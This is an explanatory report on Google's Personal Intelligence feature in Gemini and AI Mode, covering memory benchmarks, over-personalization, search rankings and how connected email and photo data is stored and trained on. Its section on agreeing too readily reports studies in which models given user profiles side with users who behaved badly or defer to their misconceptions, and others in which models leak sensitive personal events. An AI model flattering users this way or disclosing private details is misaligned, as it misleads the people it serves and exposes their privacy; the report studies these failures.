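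Those figures are probably too high for Google Photos, because few people write notes on their photos. In the test, the owners had described each item, including what was happening and how they felt about it, and another model had turned these notes into conversations. When Gemini received the photos and videos with their dates and places but without the conversations, its factual score fell from 81.0% to 57.4%. Gemini can get some of the missing context from Gmail, where a ticket may explain a picture of a stage, but it may have no other information about an ordinary photo of friends at a table.

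Zhou and colleagues also compared three systems that condense a history and pass on fewer than 2,000 tokens per question. All three used GPT-4.1-mini, which scored 72.6% when it read the full history. The best condensing system scored 69.4% and the worst 46.8%, so condensing a personal history can lose little accuracy or a lot, depending on how well it is done.

### Facts that change

The tests on invented people add something the real archives are too small to show well, which is how accuracy varies with the kind of fact. Brown and colleagues, whose benchmark gives models a person's messages and calendar without any search step, ran each of their 4,810 tests three times. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

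| Kind of question | Average score | Fully correct all three times |
|---|---|---|
| A fact from one app | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| A fact that needs both apps | 74.7% | 39.8% |
| Something that changed over time | 50.7% | 5.7% |

The right-hand column is stricter because Gemini has to succeed in all three tries and partly correct answers earn nothing. Many of the answers that failed on changed facts, where Gemini scored 5.7%, were incomplete rather than wrong. One, for example, noted that a family had dropped its plan to move house but missed one of the reasons. A partial answer may be enough for a user who wants to know which hotel is current. But even for single facts, where the average is near 90%, Gemini failed more than a quarter of the questions at least once in three tries, so a user who gets the right answer once can't assume that the same question will work again later.

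Scores on older benchmarks are higher. LongMemEval, from 2024, has 500 questions about long histories of conversations between a user and a chatbot, and it was difficult for models at the time. The best memory systems now score around 90% on it, according to *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026). The same kinds of systems score only 55% on LifeBench, which has ten invented users with about 13,000 entries each from several sources over a year. Facts are easier to find in a chat history because the user has usually stated them outright, while in a mailbox the same fact may appear only as a pharmacy receipt.

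*MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a simulated computer containing one fictional man's emails, bank records and orders. The best model fully completed 55.4% of 184 tasks. Only 13 of the tasks were simple lookups, and most required the model to operate websites, so a model could fail a task without getting the man's facts wrong.

Accuracy probably also varies between users. Huang and colleagues tuned a memory system on six simulated people and tested it on two others. The tuned system was more accurate than a basic keyword search for one of them (38.6% versus 37.3%) but less accurate for the other (37.7% versus 41.2%). Even if Google published an average, it could mislead both someone who keeps every receipt in Gmail and someone who shares an account with a spouse.

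### Right about the user, wrong about the café

The error about the investor's flight concerned his own records, and the correct answer was on his ticket. Better retrieval of personal data would help with errors like this. It would not help with errors about the outside world, such as the missing café in Johnson's review, which nothing in Johnson's Gmail could have corrected.

A recommendation usually needs both personal and public facts to be right. As a made-up example, suppose Gemini gets the personal fact right 95% of the time, and each of five public details, such as an address or opening hours, 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right 56% of the time (0.95 × 0.9⁵). Gemini can therefore be reliable about the user and still make recommendations that contain errors.

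The correct personal fact can also make the mistake harder to spot. Johnson could instantly confirm that she had lived in Ballard. Getting that right makes the answer look carefully researched, so a reader may also trust what it says about the café. But Gemini took the first fact from her own data and the second from public sources or its training data, so getting one right is weak evidence that the other is right. None of these tests measured whether users are fooled in this way, and Johnson wasn't, because she checked.

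Errors about a user's own records should be easier to catch, but often only if the user already knows the answer. The investor immediately noticed that the airline was wrong. Someone who asked because they had forgotten the airline might have gone to the wrong check-in desk.

### How far source references help

Google says Gemini will try to reference its sources. These references are most useful when an answer contradicts its source or has no source. If Gemini had linked its claim about Narita to an email, the investor could have opened the email and seen either the correct airport or a different trip. A missing link would also have warned the investor that the claim might be unsupported.

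References help less when the source is genuine but out of date. In the Portugal case, a link to the booking confirmation would have shown the user the same wrong price that misled GPT-5. The user would not have seen a link to the corrected invoice, because the model hadn't used it. Brown and colleagues required models to cite their evidence. Among flawed answers about changed facts, poor evidence was the main fault in only 4%, and omissions were far more common.

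Sometimes the stored data itself is wrong. Mei and colleagues asked GPT-5 for the name of a restaurant in Sligo, Ireland, where the user had eaten beef and fish. Two photos from the same dinner carried different place names because software had matched one photo's coordinates to a nearby kebab shop, and GPT-5 answered with the kebab shop. A reference would have led the user to a real photo of the right meal, labeled with the wrong name. Google Photos can make the same kind of mistake when it estimates where a picture was taken.

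If a booking may have changed, a user can get more out of the references by asking Gemini to list every message about it with its date, instead of asking only for the hotel or the price. The list may be incomplete, but it is more likely to include a cancellation or a second invoice.

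## Why does it misjudge what the user wants?

Hundreds of photos of golf courses show where a user has been, but not why. In Woodward's example, the user is a parent who only watches a son play. Gemini could get every date, place and face right and still suggest a golf vacation. Better search would not help, because Gemini makes the mistake when it infers what the user likes from what the user did.

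More photos would not help much either. In a made-up example, 100 of 1,000 users love golf, and another 30 don't but have a child who plays. If 20% of the golf lovers (20 people) and 60% of those parents (18 people) have hundreds of golf photos, a model that inferred a love of golf from such photos would be right only 53% of the time (20/38). A different kind of evidence, such as a receipt for the user's own clubs, would separate the two groups.

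Researchers often infer preferences by counting evidence. The first PersonaMem test, *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), gave models the changing profiles of 20 invented people. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) focused on preferences that users reveal without stating them. The latest version, *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), built 200 test users from more than a million records of social media activity. An explicit signal, such as a like, counted as one point toward a preference, and an implicit one, such as lingering on a post, counted as half a point. A long-term preference needed 20 points if the evidence was explicit and 50 if it was implicit. This rule prevents a single click from establishing a long-term preference, but 300 golf photos at half a point each would score 150, enough to classify the parent as a golfer.

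### True facts in the wrong place

Google calls over-personalization "tunnel vision". In Venkatachary's example, a user who loves coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around them. Gemini is right that the user likes coffee, which it might have inferred from café receipts and searches, but it wrongly assumes that coffee is the point of the trip. A sentence from the user about what the trip is for would correct this. Someone with a marathon coming up might ask about socks and see only running socks, or an email about a job might lead Gemini to treat every question as a software engineer's. Android Authority complained that Gemini does not separate the "work me" from the "personal me".

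A remembered preference can also be relevant to only a small part of an answer. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tests whether assistants can tell when a preference should dominate an answer, support it or be left out. For a user who likes coffee, a good Australian itinerary might include a café in Melbourne and not mention coffee again.

In Tom's Guide's *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week*, technology journalist Amanda Caswell wrote that she found Gemini's personal references so distracting that she turned the feature off. When she asked for a chicken recipe, Gemini recommended one that would save time because she would be promoting her book at a fair in September. She wrote that similar references appeared "nearly every time". She noticed the problem when she compared the answers with those from her work account, which did not use Personal Intelligence.

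With the feature off, she found the answers more focused and brainstorming less "boxed in", and she no longer had to phrase prompts carefully to avoid triggering an old memory. She named no task that became harder and said she didn't miss the feature. She may have given up some convenience, since she says AI memory in general saves her time by retaining her writing tone, formatting habits and recurring tasks. This is one person's experience, and she didn't count good and bad answers. Someone who often asks about flights or receipts would probably lose more.

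Caswell blamed her earlier chats for the stray details. According to Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*, past chats are a separate part of Personal Intelligence. So disconnecting Gmail probably would not have kept those details out of her chicken recipe.

Controlled tests show the same tendency. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with and without memory, using 1,700 questions written for 20 users. Some questions were unrelated to the user's stored memories, such as one about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS when the memories were about cooking. The tests also covered repetitive answers and undue agreement. Overall scores were 26.2% to 61.1% lower with memory. On the unrelated questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6 out of 100 without memory, 69.0 with a simple search of past conversations, and 25.7 with a more elaborate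 system called MemU.

The researchers found two likely causes. The memory systems returned personal details even when none were relevant, and the models then gave each token of memory more than twice as much attention as each token of the question. Irrelevant details can therefore affect the answer.

The harder cases are those where a preference is relevant but should still be set aside. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same request and the same remembered preference, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The right answer is hand-poured coffee if the user has enough credit for it, and coffee from the self-serve urn if the user has only enough for that. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly both times from a list of replies,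 but when it wrote its own answer to the second case, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

Eight models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, suited both written answers to their situations in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs. They used the preference both times in 71% to 92% of pairs. However, Lu and colleagues left out pairs in which an answer covered both possibilities, for example by suggesting one dish for eating alone and another for company. Users may well find such answers helpful, so the scores probably understate how useful the models are.

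### Whose preference is it?

Gemini may infer from a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets that the user likes heavy metal, and suggest more concerts. In Venkatachary's example, the tickets were a birthday present for the user's brother. The receipt doesn't show who the tickets were for. A calendar entry for the brother's birthday or an email forwarding the tickets might help, but Gemini would need a reason to look for such evidence.

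Shared accounts are harder still. A household's YouTube history may combine a teenager's music with a parent's cooking videos, with no record of who was watching. Better reasoning can't reliably work that out, so the user has to supply it.

Gemini can also mistake how people are related. Venkatachary says it may label a user's mother as their grandmother because of ambiguous text in emails, or label a sibling as a friend. The first error could plausibly happen when the user's mother signs an email to the user's children "Grandma." Telling Gemini "she is my mother" would resolve the ambiguity.

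An assistant can record its own suggestions as the user's preferences. In a case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors instead of by celebrities. The user ignored the suggestion and asked when their passport expired, but a memory system called LangMem stored the suggestion as the user's preference. Users are unlikely to correct a preference they don't know the system has stored. Google has not said how Gemini separates what users said in past chats from its own suggestions.

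### Changes that Gemini misses

Gemini may suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. It has perhaps ten years of restaurant bookings on the same date, and infers that the couple will celebrate again. A lawyer's letter or a change of address might hint at the separation, but few users have an email that states it plainly. Records of the relationship also outnumber evidence of the separation for years afterward.

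Jiang and colleagues tested a simpler change, in which a temporary interest such as planning a cruise or shipping a car had ended. GPT-5.5 relied on the expired interest in 51.4% of its answers when it used Mem0, a commercial system that retrieves short, dated facts, and in 25.7% when it used a running profile that it had written and updated itself. The model was the same in both cases, so how a system stores and retrieves memories makes a large difference. A divorce is probably harder to detect than the end of a cruise, because a cruise has an end date.

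### The rule on sensitive subjects

Google's rule against unprompted assumptions about sensitive subjects such as health may conflict with the need to notice life changes. To avoid suggesting the anniversary dinner, Gemini would have to infer a separation from private emails. It could then leave the former partner out of its suggestions without mentioning the separation. But the rule covers assumptions as well as remarks, and Google has not said whether Gemini may use an inference in this way.

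Nobody appears to have published a test of the rule in the Gemini app. The closest test is in PersonaMem-v3, where Jiang and colleagues included sensitive events such as surgery, a miscarriage or the loss of a job in test users' histories. Models had to answer ordinary requests without mentioning those events. With the user's whole history in its context window, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 38.0%, and 36.6% of its answers leaked private information. When it used a compact profile it had written, its score rose to a little over 60% and the leaks fell to 6.5%.

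The form of the data seems to matter as well as its content. The profile condensed repeated evidence into a few lines, though it may still have contained the sensitive facts. When the researchers added 40 of the original sensitive posts alongside the profile, Gemini's score on three tests of restraint fell by 5.5 points. Adding 40 ordinary posts changed the score by less than one point. Condensing did not help GPT-5.5, which scored 64.2% on the full history and 63.1% on its profile, so the benefit depends on the model. The results suggest that context packing could help Gemini be more discreet, but the researchers tested the model without any extra safeguards that Google may use in the app.

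A good test must also check that the assistant will discuss a sensitive subject when the user wants it to. *HUSH-Bench* (2026) compares answers to the same harmless prompts with and without a sensitive history, then explicitly invites the model to use that history. A model that never mentioned illness would do well on the prompts without an invitation but fail a user who asked for help preparing for a doctor's appointment.

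### Corrections that do not last

In another of Venkatachary's examples, a user tells Gemini "I don't usually eat steak", and a week later it recommends a steakhouse. He says this happens more often with ambiguous prompts. A question such as "Where should we eat tonight?" doesn't mention steak, so a search for relevant memories may miss the user's correction but find receipts from steakhouses where they ordered fish. Gemini then infers that the user likes steak. To avoid this error, it has to find the correction in the chat history and give it more weight than the receipts.

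*DynamicMem* (2026) shows how later records can push a preference that a user states only once out of a memory system's top search results. One test user's preference for detailed white papers and webinars came from a single email. A system called SimpleMem found that email at the first three checkpoints, but by the fourth, repeated records of workshops and cooking had displaced it. Two other systems became less accurate at answering questions about changed preferences. Between tests soon after the change and tests after many more records had accumulated, A-Mem's accuracy fell from 89% to 39%, and HippoRAG2's fell from 88% to 63%.

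Users also correct an assistant by reacting to what it does, for example by objecting to an interruption. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems with four models and found that none of the systems reliably adapted the assistant's behavior as the preferences expressed in these reactions changed.

### Agreeing too readily

Personal data can also make a model side with the user when it shouldn't. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American college students. They then asked models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged that the poster behaved badly. Without any personal data, 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Adding a profile condensed from a student's chats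 raised that rate by about 45 percentage points, while adding the chats themselves raised it by 12. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either.

A larger study of mostly newer models, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a smaller effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3,298 messages designed to invite undue agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile that matched the invented user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 6.97 percentage points and a range of 0.3 (Claude 4.6 Opus) to 21.4 (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. When 32,000 tokens of unrelated technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the average increase was only 2.42 points.

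Gemini may misjudge what users want partly because it condenses their data. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models with memory systems deferred to users' misconceptions more than models that read the full chat history, and that extracting memories contributed substantially to this. Jain and colleagues similarly found that profiles had a larger effect than chats for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Context packing might therefore make Gemini less likely to mention a user's illness needlessly, but more likely to agree with the user's mistaken ideas about treating it.

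### What reduces these errors

An assistant can check whether personal data is relevant before using it, but a strict check also removes useful facts. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures both effects. Half of the 18 models failed at least 53% of the cases testing whether irrelevant memories distort answers, and the median failure rate for undue agreement was 97%. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers deliberately searched for cases that made models fail. The test is more useful for comparing remedies.

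Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, used it to compare ways of presenting the same memories to seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are the average failure rates:

| What the model received | Irrelevant memories distorted the answer | Useful memories missing or only partly used |
|---|---|---|
| All memories in one list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
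| All memories, grouped under headings such as health and finance | about 47% | 20.7% |
| Only memories with a cosine similarity to the question above 0.5 | 24.4% | 71.3% |

The similarity check prevented more than half of the distorted answers, but at that setting it made the memory nearly useless. The version of grouping that let a model add new headings where the standard ones did not fit prevented fewer distorted answers, but did not make the memory less useful. Neither similarity nor headings can always determine what is relevant. Coffee shops are closely related to travel, for example, but a trip to Australia may have nothing to do with coffee. Grouping also left undue agreement almost unchanged, at around 95%.

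Asking models to judge relevance has had mixed results. Hu and colleagues tried several such checks, along with methods that condense the retrieved memories. The most effective raised scores for avoiding over-personalization by up to 20.0%, but often lowered scores for remembering users' facts, by as much as 8.5%. Methods that preserved those facts raised the over-personalization scores by at most 6.7%. PairPref tested a stricter instruction, which stated that a preference can be true without applying to the situation. This reduced Claude Opus 5's misuse of preferences in multiple-choice answers from 11.5% to 3.6%, but models writing their own answers still tended to use the preference whether or not it applied.

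Users can provide information that a relevance check can't infer. By writing "Plan a trip to Australia for my parents, who want to see wildlife", a user specifies who the trip is for and what it should focus on. The PairPref results suggest that hints about the situation are often not enough, so adding "ignore my own interests" is probably safer. The study left out such direct instructions, so it does not show how well they work.

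A saved correction, such as "the concert tickets were for my brother", spares the user from repeating the explanation, but it works only if Gemini retrieves it when it's relevant. Including an important correction in the request avoids that problem. Corrections work best for isolated errors, since a user who shares a YouTube account can't explain who watched every video.

Disconnecting an app is more dependable when most of its data belongs to someone else. With a shared YouTube account, the user may lose little. Disconnecting Google Workspace because of one misleading receipt would also cut off Gemini's access to flight bookings and calendar entries, and Gemini could still draw on past chats. Turning off personalization for a single chat keeps out misleading details from those chats too, but a vegetarian asking for a recipe then has to mention their diet again.

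## What does Personal Intelligence do in Google Search?

Google added Personal Intelligence to AI Mode in Search on January 22, 2026, eight days after launching it in the Gemini app. A user could then ask for a coat for an upcoming trip without saying where the trip was. Because people use Search to find shops and articles, a user's email and photos can affect which websites they see in AI Mode.

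Robby Stein, vice president of product for Google Search, announced the feature in *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*. It began as an experiment in Labs, where Google lets people try unfinished features, and was available only in English in the United States. Users needed a personal account and a Google AI Pro or Ultra subscription, and could choose to connect Gmail and Google Photos. Stein warned that AI Mode might link unrelated topics or misread the context, and suggested correcting it with a follow-up message.

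### Which data AI Mode can use

The Gemini app could use Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search history from the start. At launch, AI Mode connected only to Gmail and Photos, but it is part of Search, so it needs no separate connection to a user's past searches. Google required people to turn on Web & App Activity and Search personalization before they could connect Gmail or Photos. AI Mode had also offered some personalization before the launch. In August 2025, people in a Labs experiment began to get restaurant suggestions that matched their tastes, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Now In 180 Countries & Gains Agentic Features*.

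That leaves YouTube as the main difference, though even that difference is unclear. *The Power of Personal Intelligence in Gemini and AI Mode* (Gabe, 2026) describes icons in AI Mode that show which personal source an answer used, and lists YouTube as one of those sources.

According to Google's help page, a user who connects Gmail to improve AI Mode also permits the other Search services to access it, including Maps, Shopping, News, Flights, Hotels and Translate. Google does not explain on that page what each service does with this access. Google also tells users to turn on "smart features" in Gmail for more personal results, a setting that is easy to miss because it is in a different app.

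### Shopping for a coat

Google's main example is a user who needs a new coat for a trip. AI Mode finds a flight confirmation in Gmail for a March trip to Chicago. It uses those details and the user's brand preferences to suggest windproof, versatile coats.

AI Mode normally divides a question into subtopics and runs separate web searches for each. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Gemini 3 wrote these searches at launch and that the larger Gemini 3 Pro handled the most complex questions. In the coat example, AI Mode has to find the destination before it can look up the weather.

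Each part of the finished answer can go wrong in its own way:

| Part of the answer | Where it probably comes from | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The trip is to Chicago in March | A flight confirmation in Gmail | The user only changes planes in Chicago |
| The user prefers certain brands | Receipts in Gmail | The coats were gifts, or the user disliked them |
| Chicago is cold and windy in March | The public web | That week is unusually warm |
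| A particular coat is windproof and in stock | A shop's website | The page is out of date |

The flight confirmation saves the user little work here, because they could type "windproof coat for Chicago in March" and get most of the same help without connecting any apps. Typing the brands would take longer, but inferring them is also riskier than inferring the destination, because a shopper who wants a change from the old coat would have to say so.

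Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026) gives a better case for the feature. A user describes a fault in a device without remembering the model, and AI Mode finds the model on the receipt and gives the right steps for a reset. This helps with a router, for example, because few people know the model number but they can check AI Mode's answer against the label. Another example in the post, suggesting a meal during a layover, requires more information. AI Mode has to know the user's tastes, both gates, the walk between them and the time until boarding. Airlines change gates on the day of the flight, so an old email is a poor source for a gate number.

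In Stein's own shopping example, AI Mode identified a sneaker brand he had just bought and suggested a style he had not seen, which he bought at once. Such information is also valuable to advertisers. In October, Google changed its privacy policy to let insights from connected apps shape the ads in AI Mode (Osmundson, 2026, *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*).

### From US subscribers to nearly 200 countries

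Google dropped the subscription requirement in the United States on March 17, so everyone there with an eligible personal account could use the feature in AI Mode. Elsewhere, Google offered it to paying subscribers first. Stein announced that worldwide rollout on May 6, according to Jetstream's *AI Mode “Personal Intelligence” Goes Global* (2026), and the feature reached Japan around May 8, according to Jetstream's *Google AI Mode “Personal Intelligence” Now Available in Japan* (2026).

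The free version followed within two weeks. On May 19, at its annual developer conference, Google began expanding the feature to nearly 200 countries and territories in 98 languages, with no subscription required. In *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026), Google also promised a connection to Calendar, which was in place by November. The same list reports that AI Mode has more than a billion monthly users, but Google did not say how many of them had connected an app.

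Google evidently wanted more AI Mode users to add Personal Intelligence. In early November, some people who opened AI Mode saw a pop-up with the text "Supercharge Search with Personal Intelligence". Schwartz (2026), in *Google Pushing AI Mode Users To Add Personal Intelligence*, found the pop-up "a bit extreme", though he noted that Google had done similar things before.

It is unclear whether the May expansion included the European Union and the United Kingdom, because Google's announcement gave a total of "nearly 200" but didn't list the countries. Budaraju (2025), in *AI Mode is now available in more languages and locations*, reports that AI Mode itself is available in over 200 countries and territories, including many in Europe. The EU and the UK make up 28 countries. If Google had removed all of them from a list of 205, for example, 177 would be left, which is low for "nearly 200". This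 weakly suggests that at least some are included, but the full list may have been much longer than 205. The Gemini app's excluded countries don't settle the question, because Google released the two products separately. Google also warns that the Photos connection is missing in some regions where the feature is available.

The next large addition came on November 23, when Google began letting users connect Google Wallet, which holds payment cards and passes. Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026) described suggested uses, such as finding ways to cut everyday spending or choosing the card with the best cash back for a purchase. AI Mode can read the account information but can't move or invest money. Google had added a Wallet connection to the Gemini app ten days earlier.

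Google promised two more connections "in the coming weeks". A Google Drive connection would let AI Mode read documents, spreadsheets and PDFs, for example to plan for tax season. A Gemini app connection would let users start on an idea in one product and continue in the other. Schenck (2026), in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence*, wrote that AI Mode could already see a user's Gemini history, which seems to conflict with Google's description of that connection as still to come. As of early December, Google does not appear to have announced that either connection is available.

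### Personalizing from recent searches

In the November announcement, *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*, Stein (2026) also said that AI Mode and AI Overviews will take more account of a person's recent searches. Users do not need to connect anything for this. AI Overviews are the short AI-written summaries on an ordinary results page, so people can see this personalization without choosing AI Mode. Someone who compared hotels in Lisbon on Monday could start a new thread on Tuesday and ask about day trips without naming the city.

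Search can use Gmail as a source only if the user agrees to connect it, but recent searches are already in the account if the user has let Google save them. According to Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*, one setting saves this history and another lets Google use it to tailor results. When Google introduced these settings in 2026, it carried over people's earlier choices. It turned both on for anyone who had the two older settings, Web & App Activity and Search personalization, on. People who had allowed only Web & App Activity got a saved history but no tailored recommendations.

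A user who dismissed the pop-up and never connected an app may therefore still get personalized answers. Google's naming adds to the confusion. *AI Mode Personal Intelligence* (Chen, 2026) quotes a Google help page that treats using past searches as part of Personal Intelligence and connecting apps as a further step.

Recent searches usually reflect what a person is doing now better than years of receipts do, but a search is weaker evidence of their plans than a booking. Someone who compared hotels in Lisbon may have decided on Porto, or may have been helping a friend. Older searches can also affect answers on unrelated topics. In Google's example, AI Mode may use tennis to explain physics to someone who often searches for the sport.

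Google plans to put a "Personalization" icon under tailored answers to show what context AI Mode used. Users will be able to correct that context in the conversation with a message such as "I'm no longer a vegetarian". They can also turn personalization off in the Search settings. For a single conversation, they can use a temporary thread, which is not personalized and stays out of their history. Google's *Temporary threads are now available in AI Mode in Search* (2026) announced this option on November 17.

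As with the Gemini app, AI Mode can retain a detail from an app after the user disconnects that app. The saved history includes AI Mode's answers, which may mention a hotel from Gmail, and Google confirms that disconnecting an app does not delete anything from this history.

### Why rankings become harder to measure

Many businesses depend on visitors from Google and pay for search engine optimization (SEO), which is work to make a site rank higher in search results. They measure progress with rank-tracking tools, which typically send a query to Google regularly and record where the site appears. This works reasonably well if most people see similar results. Location and search history caused some variation even before Personal Intelligence, but two people who searched for the best winter coat would usually see many of the same links.

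With Personal Intelligence, one person may get coats for Chicago from a brand they have bought before, while another may get raincoats for Lisbon. Gabe, who advises companies on search, tried this with his own account soon after the launch. AI Mode recommended football jerseys that matched his teams and planned a day in Princeton around places he likes. It also suggested LED signs that resembled one he owned and linked to his photo of it. He concluded that tracking tools cannot capture such answers. After the November expansion, Montti (2026) argued in *Google's Expansion Of Personal Intelligence Will Change SEO* that it could fundamentally change SEO.

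A made-up shop shows the problem. Suppose it appears in 40% of AI Mode's answers to people who have bought from it before, and in 5% of answers to everyone else. If past customers make up 10% of the people asking, the shop's real rate is:

0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 5% = 8.5%

A tracking tool has no receipts in its inbox, so it reports 5%. If the shop wins more customers and their share of the people asking doubles to 20%, the real rate rises to 12%. The tool still reports 5%, so the shop would conclude that its efforts had achieved nothing.

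Gabe is right about tools that send queries from empty accounts, but "no way" is too strong, because a company could pay real users to share the answers they get. With a random panel of 1,000 people, the shop's 8.5% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from 12%. Recruiting a representative panel is the harder problem, because the answers may contain members' travel plans and purchases, and the people willing to share them may not be typical.

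Gabe advises companies to build a well-known brand and publish content that others cite, because tricks aimed at a single standard answer will stop working. The made-up shop partly supports this advice, since it gained visibility by winning customers. But the example also suggests that established shops have an advantage. A new competitor with a better coat has no past customers, so it appears in only 5% of answers until it attracts customers some other way.

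### Do people see fewer sources?

Google argues that personalization helps people discover things. Stein wrote that in testing he found things he would never have considered, and in its March announcement Google promised "hidden gems" in Chicago instead of generic top-ten lists. In another example from the announcement, AI Mode suggests poetry to someone who enjoys reading and nature, which would be a real discovery. Stein's sneaker example is less convincing, because the new style came from a brand he had just bought.

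The examples from Gabe's account are mixed. His plan for a day in Princeton included some of his favorite restaurants, which is pleasant but told him little new. In the Gemini app, he asked for the latest news from his favorite publications and got it. He warned publishers that their visibility might depend on which publications Gemini infers a user prefers. But because he asked for his favorites, the test does not show that Gemini would prioritize them for someone who only asked for the news.

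One enthusiast ran these tests, and he did not compare the answers with those he would have got with personalization off. Google's launch posts from January, March and May give no figures for how many different websites people see with and without the feature. The memory tests by Hu and colleagues offer only indirect evidence, because they covered repetitive answers but did not count websites.

A proper measurement would count both the different websites shown across all answers and the unfamiliar ones shown to each person, because personalization could increase the first number while reducing the second. Suppose ten people ask for coats and, without personalization, all see the same five shops, none of which they have used. With personalization, two of those shops might still appear in every answer, while the other three are replaced by shops that only that person has bought from. The ten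 answers would then include 32 shops instead of five, but each person would see only two unfamiliar shops instead of five. A small shop with loyal customers might welcome this, but a new shop or a shopper looking for ideas would not.

News publishers have a further reason to worry, because they usually need readers to visit their sites, whereas a shop can still sell a coat that AI Mode only mentions. When AI Mode expanded in Europe, The Decoder's *Google expands AI-powered search mode to Europe* described Google as turning into an "omni-publisher", a trend it considered troubling for the wider web. People may read Google's answer and click on fewer links, and personalization could add to this. Someone packing for Chicago has less reason to open a general article on what to bring if Google's answer already accounts for their travel dates and wardrobe.

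Google has also given people more to do without leaving AI Mode. In July, *Connect more of your apps to Search* (Mistry and Araújo, 2026) announced connections to outside services such as Instacart, so a user planning a barbecue can send ingredients straight to a shopping cart. These connections are separate from those to Gmail or Photos. Search Engine Land warned that they could affect how much traffic and control brands get after a search. The outlet's owner, Semrush, sells tools for tracking visibility in AI search, and Gabe advises companies on the same subject, so both have a commercial interest in the problem. That doesn't make them wrong, but publishers' own visitor numbers would be better evidence.

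Google replies that AI Mode brings people to the web. Its answers include links, and when Google isn't confident enough in an AI answer, AI Mode may show a set of web links instead. In May, the company reported that AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch and that total Search queries were at a record high. But these figures don't include the clicks that publishers need, so they don't show whether publishers gained or lost. For example, if searches grew by 20% but the share that led to a click dropped from 40% to 30%, websites would get 10% fewer visits.

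## What happens to the personal data Gemini reads?

When Gemini reads an email to answer a question, Google can save text from that email with the chat, train models on it and show it to human reviewers. Google does not train its models on the user's whole mailbox. Suppose a user's sister emails, "Friday dinner is at 8, not 7. Dad's test results came back, so call me first." The user forgets the new time and asks the Gemini app when dinner is.

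### Where the email goes

The original email stays in Gmail. Gemini's search finds it, and either the full text or a condensed version enters the context window along with the question. Gemini answers that dinner is at 8 and may add that the sister wants a call about the test results.

According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), updated in October, the company collects the user's question, Gemini's answer, information from connected apps, a record of the model's reasoning steps, and "insights" that Gemini generates about the user. When Keep Activity is on, Google saves chats in the user's history, called Gemini Apps Activity. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* confirms that this history includes data from the connected apps. The page does not explain whether a user who opens the history sees everything Gemini retrieved or only the question and answer.

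The sister's words can therefore be stored in two places, under different rules. If the user then asks for directions to the restaurant, Gemini passes the address to Google Maps, which may keep it as well. Google saves the location of the user's device only as a general area of more than three square kilometers with at least 1,000 users. But if Gemini's answer includes the restaurant's street address, that address stays in the saved chat.

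### What "directly" leaves open

Google's promise not to train generative AI models "directly" on a user's Gmail inbox or Photos library also covers other Workspace apps, such as Drive and Calendar. For example, if Gemini reads 200 of the 50,000 emails in a mailbox to answer a request, the other 49,800 don't become training material through that request.

The promise doesn't cover what Gemini takes from the emails it reads. Google trains on prompts, responses and information about how the models produced those responses, as well as the summaries, excerpts, generated media and inferences that help Gemini answer. Google says that when an email is brief or especially relevant, "the summary may just be the email". The sister's email is both, so Google could train on all of it, including the sentence about the test results, without breaking its promise.

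Readers of the launch post could easily have missed this, because Woodward gave only prompts and responses as examples. Venkatachary added the rest in his technical paper the same month. Even Woodward's shorter list includes responses, and Gemini's response to him contained his license plate number. His assurance that Google doesn't train its systems to learn the number therefore depends on a filter that removes it first.

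### Filtering out personal details

Before training, Google takes steps to reduce the personal information in these chats or applies techniques such as differential privacy, except when it is dealing with abuse or harm. Google therefore does not promise to remove all the personal information, or to use both protections on every chat.

A simple filter looks for details such as names, phone numbers and account numbers. It would find nothing to remove from the sister's email. That may not matter here, because thousands of people could have written the same two sentences. But an email that mentions a rare disease, a small town and a particular school could identify someone even if it contains no names.

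O'Shei (2026), in *Google opens consumer Drive and email to human review*, claims that automated filters "routinely" miss reservation codes and account numbers. O'Shei, who teaches app development at Université Paris 8, gives no error rate in the post, and Google doesn't appear to have published one.

Differential privacy does not depend on recognizing private details. It limits how much any one record can change the trained model, usually by adding random noise during training. In its simplest form, the guarantee compares two sets of training data, D and D′, that are identical except for one record. For any outcome S:

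P(S after training on D) ≤ e^ε × P(S after training on D′)

The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is, and smaller values mean stronger protection. Suppose a model trained without the sister's email has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain sentence about the father. If ε is 1, including the email can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million. If ε is 10, the limit is about 22,000 in a million, or 2.2%, which is a weak guarantee.

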